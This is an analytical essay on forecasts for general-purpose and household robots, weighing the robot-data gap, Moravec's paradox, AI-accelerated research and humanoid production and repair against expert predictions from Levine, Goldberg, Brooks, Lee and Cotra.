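Much of the delay comes from rare failures. Lee recalls that ten years ago Waymo's software handled 99% of cases correctly, and nobody could tell how long it would take to reach 99.99%. That improvement requires cutting failures by a factor of 100, which means halving them about 6.6 times. If each halving takes one year, the wait is about seven years. If each takes two, it is about 13.

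Levine gives two reasons why household robots may improve faster than self-driving cars did. Software for understanding camera images is far better than it was in 2009, when Google began its self-driving project. A robot can also start with a small job and learn from its mistakes, because folding a shirt badly does little harm, whereas a driving mistake can kill someone. The second reason holds for laundry and dishes but is weaker for a robot that uses a stove or lifts an elderly person out of bed.

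A second argument is Moravec's paradox, named after the roboticist Hans Moravec: many tasks that are hard for people, such as chess, are easy for machines, while many that people do without thinking are hard for machines. Goldberg's example is picking up a glass, which requires a robot to see exactly where the glass is, move its fingertips there and close them in the right way. People don't notice themselves doing this, so they underestimate how hard it is, as the 2016 survey respondents apparently did. They also can't describe it well. The internet is full of written proofs and computer code but contains almost no record of how hard fingers should press, so a model that learns from text can learn much more about mathematics than about grasping.

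The paradox describes what has happened so far, and we can't use it to predict when it will stop being true. Walking was once considered hard for robots, but a simulated four-legged robot can now learn it in minutes. Goldberg said in 2025 that no robot could pick up a wine glass or change a light bulb. That was probably too sweeping, since robots have done tasks as delicate as inserting a key, but doing such tasks reliably in any home is still a long way off.

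### The 100,000-year data gap

*Closing the 100,000 Year “Data Gap” in Robotics* (Goldberg, 2025) gives the best-known estimate of how much data robots lack. A person would need about 100,000 years to read or view the text and images used to train a large vision-language model. The largest set of robot recordings Goldberg knew of at the time totaled about one year.

The first figure is easy to reproduce roughly. DeepSeek trained the base model for R1 on 14.8 trillion tokens. At 0.75 words per token and a reading speed of 240 words a minute, without sleep, that takes

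14.8 trillion × 0.75 / 240 ≈ 46 billion minutes ≈ 88,000 years

Goldberg points out that at one year of data per year, robots would need 100,000 years to catch up. He makes the calculation to show that recording has to become much faster, and it already has. Generalist's GEN-0 had 270,000 hours in November 2025, which is about 31 years. The number of doublings still needed was

log₂(100,000 / 31) ≈ 11.7

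Reaching that many hours would take about six years, until 2031, at two doublings a year, or about 12 years, until 2037, at one. Generalist's next model, announced five months later, used more than half a million hours, nearly twice as many as the previous one, so the faster rate is realistic for now. If the company kept adding 10,000 hours a week, as it did in 2025, it would need almost 1,700 years.

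Exponential growth in recordings requires exponential growth in the number of people making them. The full 100,000 years is about 877 million hours, which would occupy about 73,000 people full-time for six years. At an assumed $20 an hour, their wages would total $17.5 billion. The robotics industry as a whole could probably pay that, since McKinsey estimates that investors put $21 billion into general-purpose robots in the first eight months of 2026.

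It is harder to say whether 100,000 years is the right target. Goldberg thinks robots may need more data than language models because physical skill is more complex. They may also need less, because robot models now start from networks that have already learned about objects and language from the web. The target matters much less than the growth rate, because a tenfold error in the target would shift the forecast by only 3.3 doublings, which is under two years at the faster rate.

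The calculation also treats every hour of data as equally useful. Web text covers nearly every subject, but a company that pays for recordings may end up with many hours of the same task, such as folding boxes. Nobody knows how good a robot would be once the data gap closed. Under Generalist's scaling formula, 3,200 times as much data would cut the error in predicting actions by 55% if the exponent α is 0.1 and by 98% if it is 0.5.

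Goldberg proposes to put robots to work now, with conventional engineering for whatever learning can't yet handle, and to record what they do. Ambi Robotics, a company he co-founded, has collected 22 years of data in four years by sorting more than 100 million packages. This data covers only one job, but Goldberg expects robots to spread from such jobs to similar ones, which would gradually add variety. He accepts that general-purpose robots will eventually become common.

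### Reasons robots could come sooner

Several causes of the slump have changed. Robotics companies now have the pretrained models and much of the data that OpenAI lacked in 2020, as well as far more money. But people still have to reset most scenes by hand, and general models still do badly on long or unfamiliar tasks.

Robots may also need fewer hours of their own data. Generalist pretrained GEN-1 entirely on recordings of people wearing its devices. Goldberg estimates that YouTube holds about 35,000 years of video. If researchers could extract usable movements from a tenth of it, they would have about 60 times as much data as Generalist used to pretrain GEN-1. Goldberg doubts that they can do so soon, because flat images don't show exactly how fingers and objects move in three dimensions. An investor is more hopeful in a Smart Industry opinion piece, *Robotics isn’t having its ChatGPT moment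 just yet*, and reports that some companies pretrain on video and then need only 10 hours of demonstrations. The piece names no companies or tests, and the investor concedes that turning predicted video into real-time movement is still an unsolved problem.

Simulation can supply unlimited hours of practice, and has done so for walking. But Goldberg notes that when a robot handles objects, an error of less than a millimetre can make it drop a glass of water. Simulated practice is therefore more likely to reduce the need for real data than to eliminate it.

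The newest argument is that AI now speeds up research itself. Lifland and colleagues infer from METR's estimate that AI has made progress at Anthropic 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. Their own most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance of such a speed-up by November 2026. However, the estimate is for AI models, and robotics involves more physical work. If AI makes a fraction f of a project s times faster and leaves the rest unchanged, the whole project speeds up by

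1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

Suppose half the time in a robotics project is spent on code, design and analysis, and half on building hardware and running tests. If AI makes the first half ten times faster, the whole project goes only 1.8 times faster. Even infinitely fast AI could only double the project's speed. If physical work takes only a fifth of the time, the limit rises to five times. Better simulators also raise the limit, because they move some work from physical testing to software, which AI can speed up.

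AI that outperformed all human experts could speed up existing projects and might also find ways to learn from much less data. Levine thinks household robots need a good combination of known ideas more than fundamentally new ones, and such an AI might find that combination quickly. Cotra's forecast relies partly on large increases in AI's general intelligence, and she doesn't rule out that such an AI would skip ordinary robots and design tiny, partly biological machines. Lee thinks those machines might take decades. If the AI Futures Project is right about 2027, Levine's date for household robots becomes more plausible, but a new robot hand would still have to survive thousands of hours of use before anyone could rely on it.

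### From one working robot to millions

Lee expects it to take 10 to 20 years to go from a humanoid prototype with all the necessary abilities to 100 million or a billion affordable humanoids. Brooks is more pessimistic in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*. He says software typically takes 20 years or more to spread widely, hardware takes longer, and the technologies that reshaped the world economy needed over 50 years of large-scale use to do so.

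Humanoid production provides a way to check Lee's range. If manufacturers ship N₀ robots this year and output grows by a fraction g each year, the total after t more years is

N₀ · ((1 + g)ᵗ⁺¹ − 1) / g

One research firm expects about 60,000 robots to ship in 2026. If output doubles every year, the cumulative total reaches 100 million in about 2036. If output grows 38% a year, it reaches 100 million in about 2045. Brooks gives 38% as the annual growth rate of SpaceX's Falcon 9 launches over eight years, and considers it very high for any complex technology. Both dates assume that no robot wears out and that buyers want all of them.

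Shipments grew much faster than that in the first half of 2026, to nearly four times the number a year earlier, but from a tiny base. Brooks mocks one chief executive's claim that humanoids will be in 10% of American homes by 2030, which would require about 13 million robots. To reach that number, output would have to grow 3.5-fold every year, and every robot would have to go to an American home. The United States has also banned imports of new models from China, which makes nearly all humanoids.

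Robots also have to last. Lee imagines one whose elbow motor fails after a week. Keeping 100 million such robots working would take 5.2 billion repairs a year. At an hour each, those repairs would occupy 2.6 million full-time workers. If each robot failed only once a year, 50,000 workers would be enough. Simpler machines can be durable. One robot from Rethink Robotics, Brooks's former company, had arms but no legs and ran for 35,236 hours in a factory.

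Safety rules are another difficulty for robots with legs. Industrial robots have an emergency button that cuts the power, but a balancing humanoid may fall on someone if its motors stop. Rethink solved a similar problem with a circuit that braked the arms when the power went off, and Brooks thinks someone may find an equivalent for legs. Manufacturers can reduce the danger by making humanoids lighter, but a light robot can't support an elderly person who stumbles. Robots on wheels avoid much of the balancing problem, but they can't climb stairs.

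Lee expects machines to take over 95 to 99% of many jobs while people do the rest. Those people have to be where the work is, such as at a particular mine in Chile, so he thinks a machine economy would still need far more than a few thousand humans. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to handle most of the remaining tasks, as chatbots came to handle many kinds of writing at once. Cotra thinks the main obstacle is robots' intelligence, which can improve as fast as software does, while Lee puts more weight on hands, batteries and repair costs.

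Lee said that a rapid rise in the number of humanoids, even unimpressive ones, would be a sign that he was wrong. The 2026 shipments are therefore slight evidence for Cotra's view. They would be stronger evidence if most buyers used the robots for routine work instead of trials, research and greeting shoppers.

### A technical limit or a shift of attention

The slump supports different forecasts depending on what caused it. If researchers left mainly because language models were more exciting, robotics can now make up the lost years, and its slow progress from 2018 to 2023 is a poor guide to its future pace. If they left because the methods did not work, more money and people will help only where the methods have changed.

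There is evidence that both technical difficulty and lack of attention slowed robotics. OpenAI's robot hand failed most full scrambles of the Rubik's Cube despite a well-funded team and an enormous amount of simulated practice, and more attention would probably not have fixed that. But Google and its partners released their million recorded attempts two years after Wojciech Zaremba had suggested collecting that many. If robotics had stayed fashionable, someone might have done it as soon as he suggested it. That might have sped up progress by less than two years, because RT-2 also depended on vision-language models that were just becoming good enough.

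Lost attention therefore seems to justify making a forecast a year or two earlier, not ten. Levine's forecast of 2030 also depends on demonstrations and practice continuing to improve robots as quickly as they have since 2024, and on those gains extending to long jobs in unfamiliar homes. The case for Goldberg's and Brooks's later dates rests on the technical limit, particularly the view that touch, contact and variety are still unsolved. That case would be much weaker if robots did well on hundreds of household tasks that their makers had not chosen.

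The cause of the slump doesn't affect forecasts for computer work, which never depended on robots. It also has little effect on how quickly robots can be manufactured. Even if a robot could run a household in 2030, and factories had doubled their output of humanoids every year since 2026, there would be fewer than two million humanoids in the world by the end of 2030.
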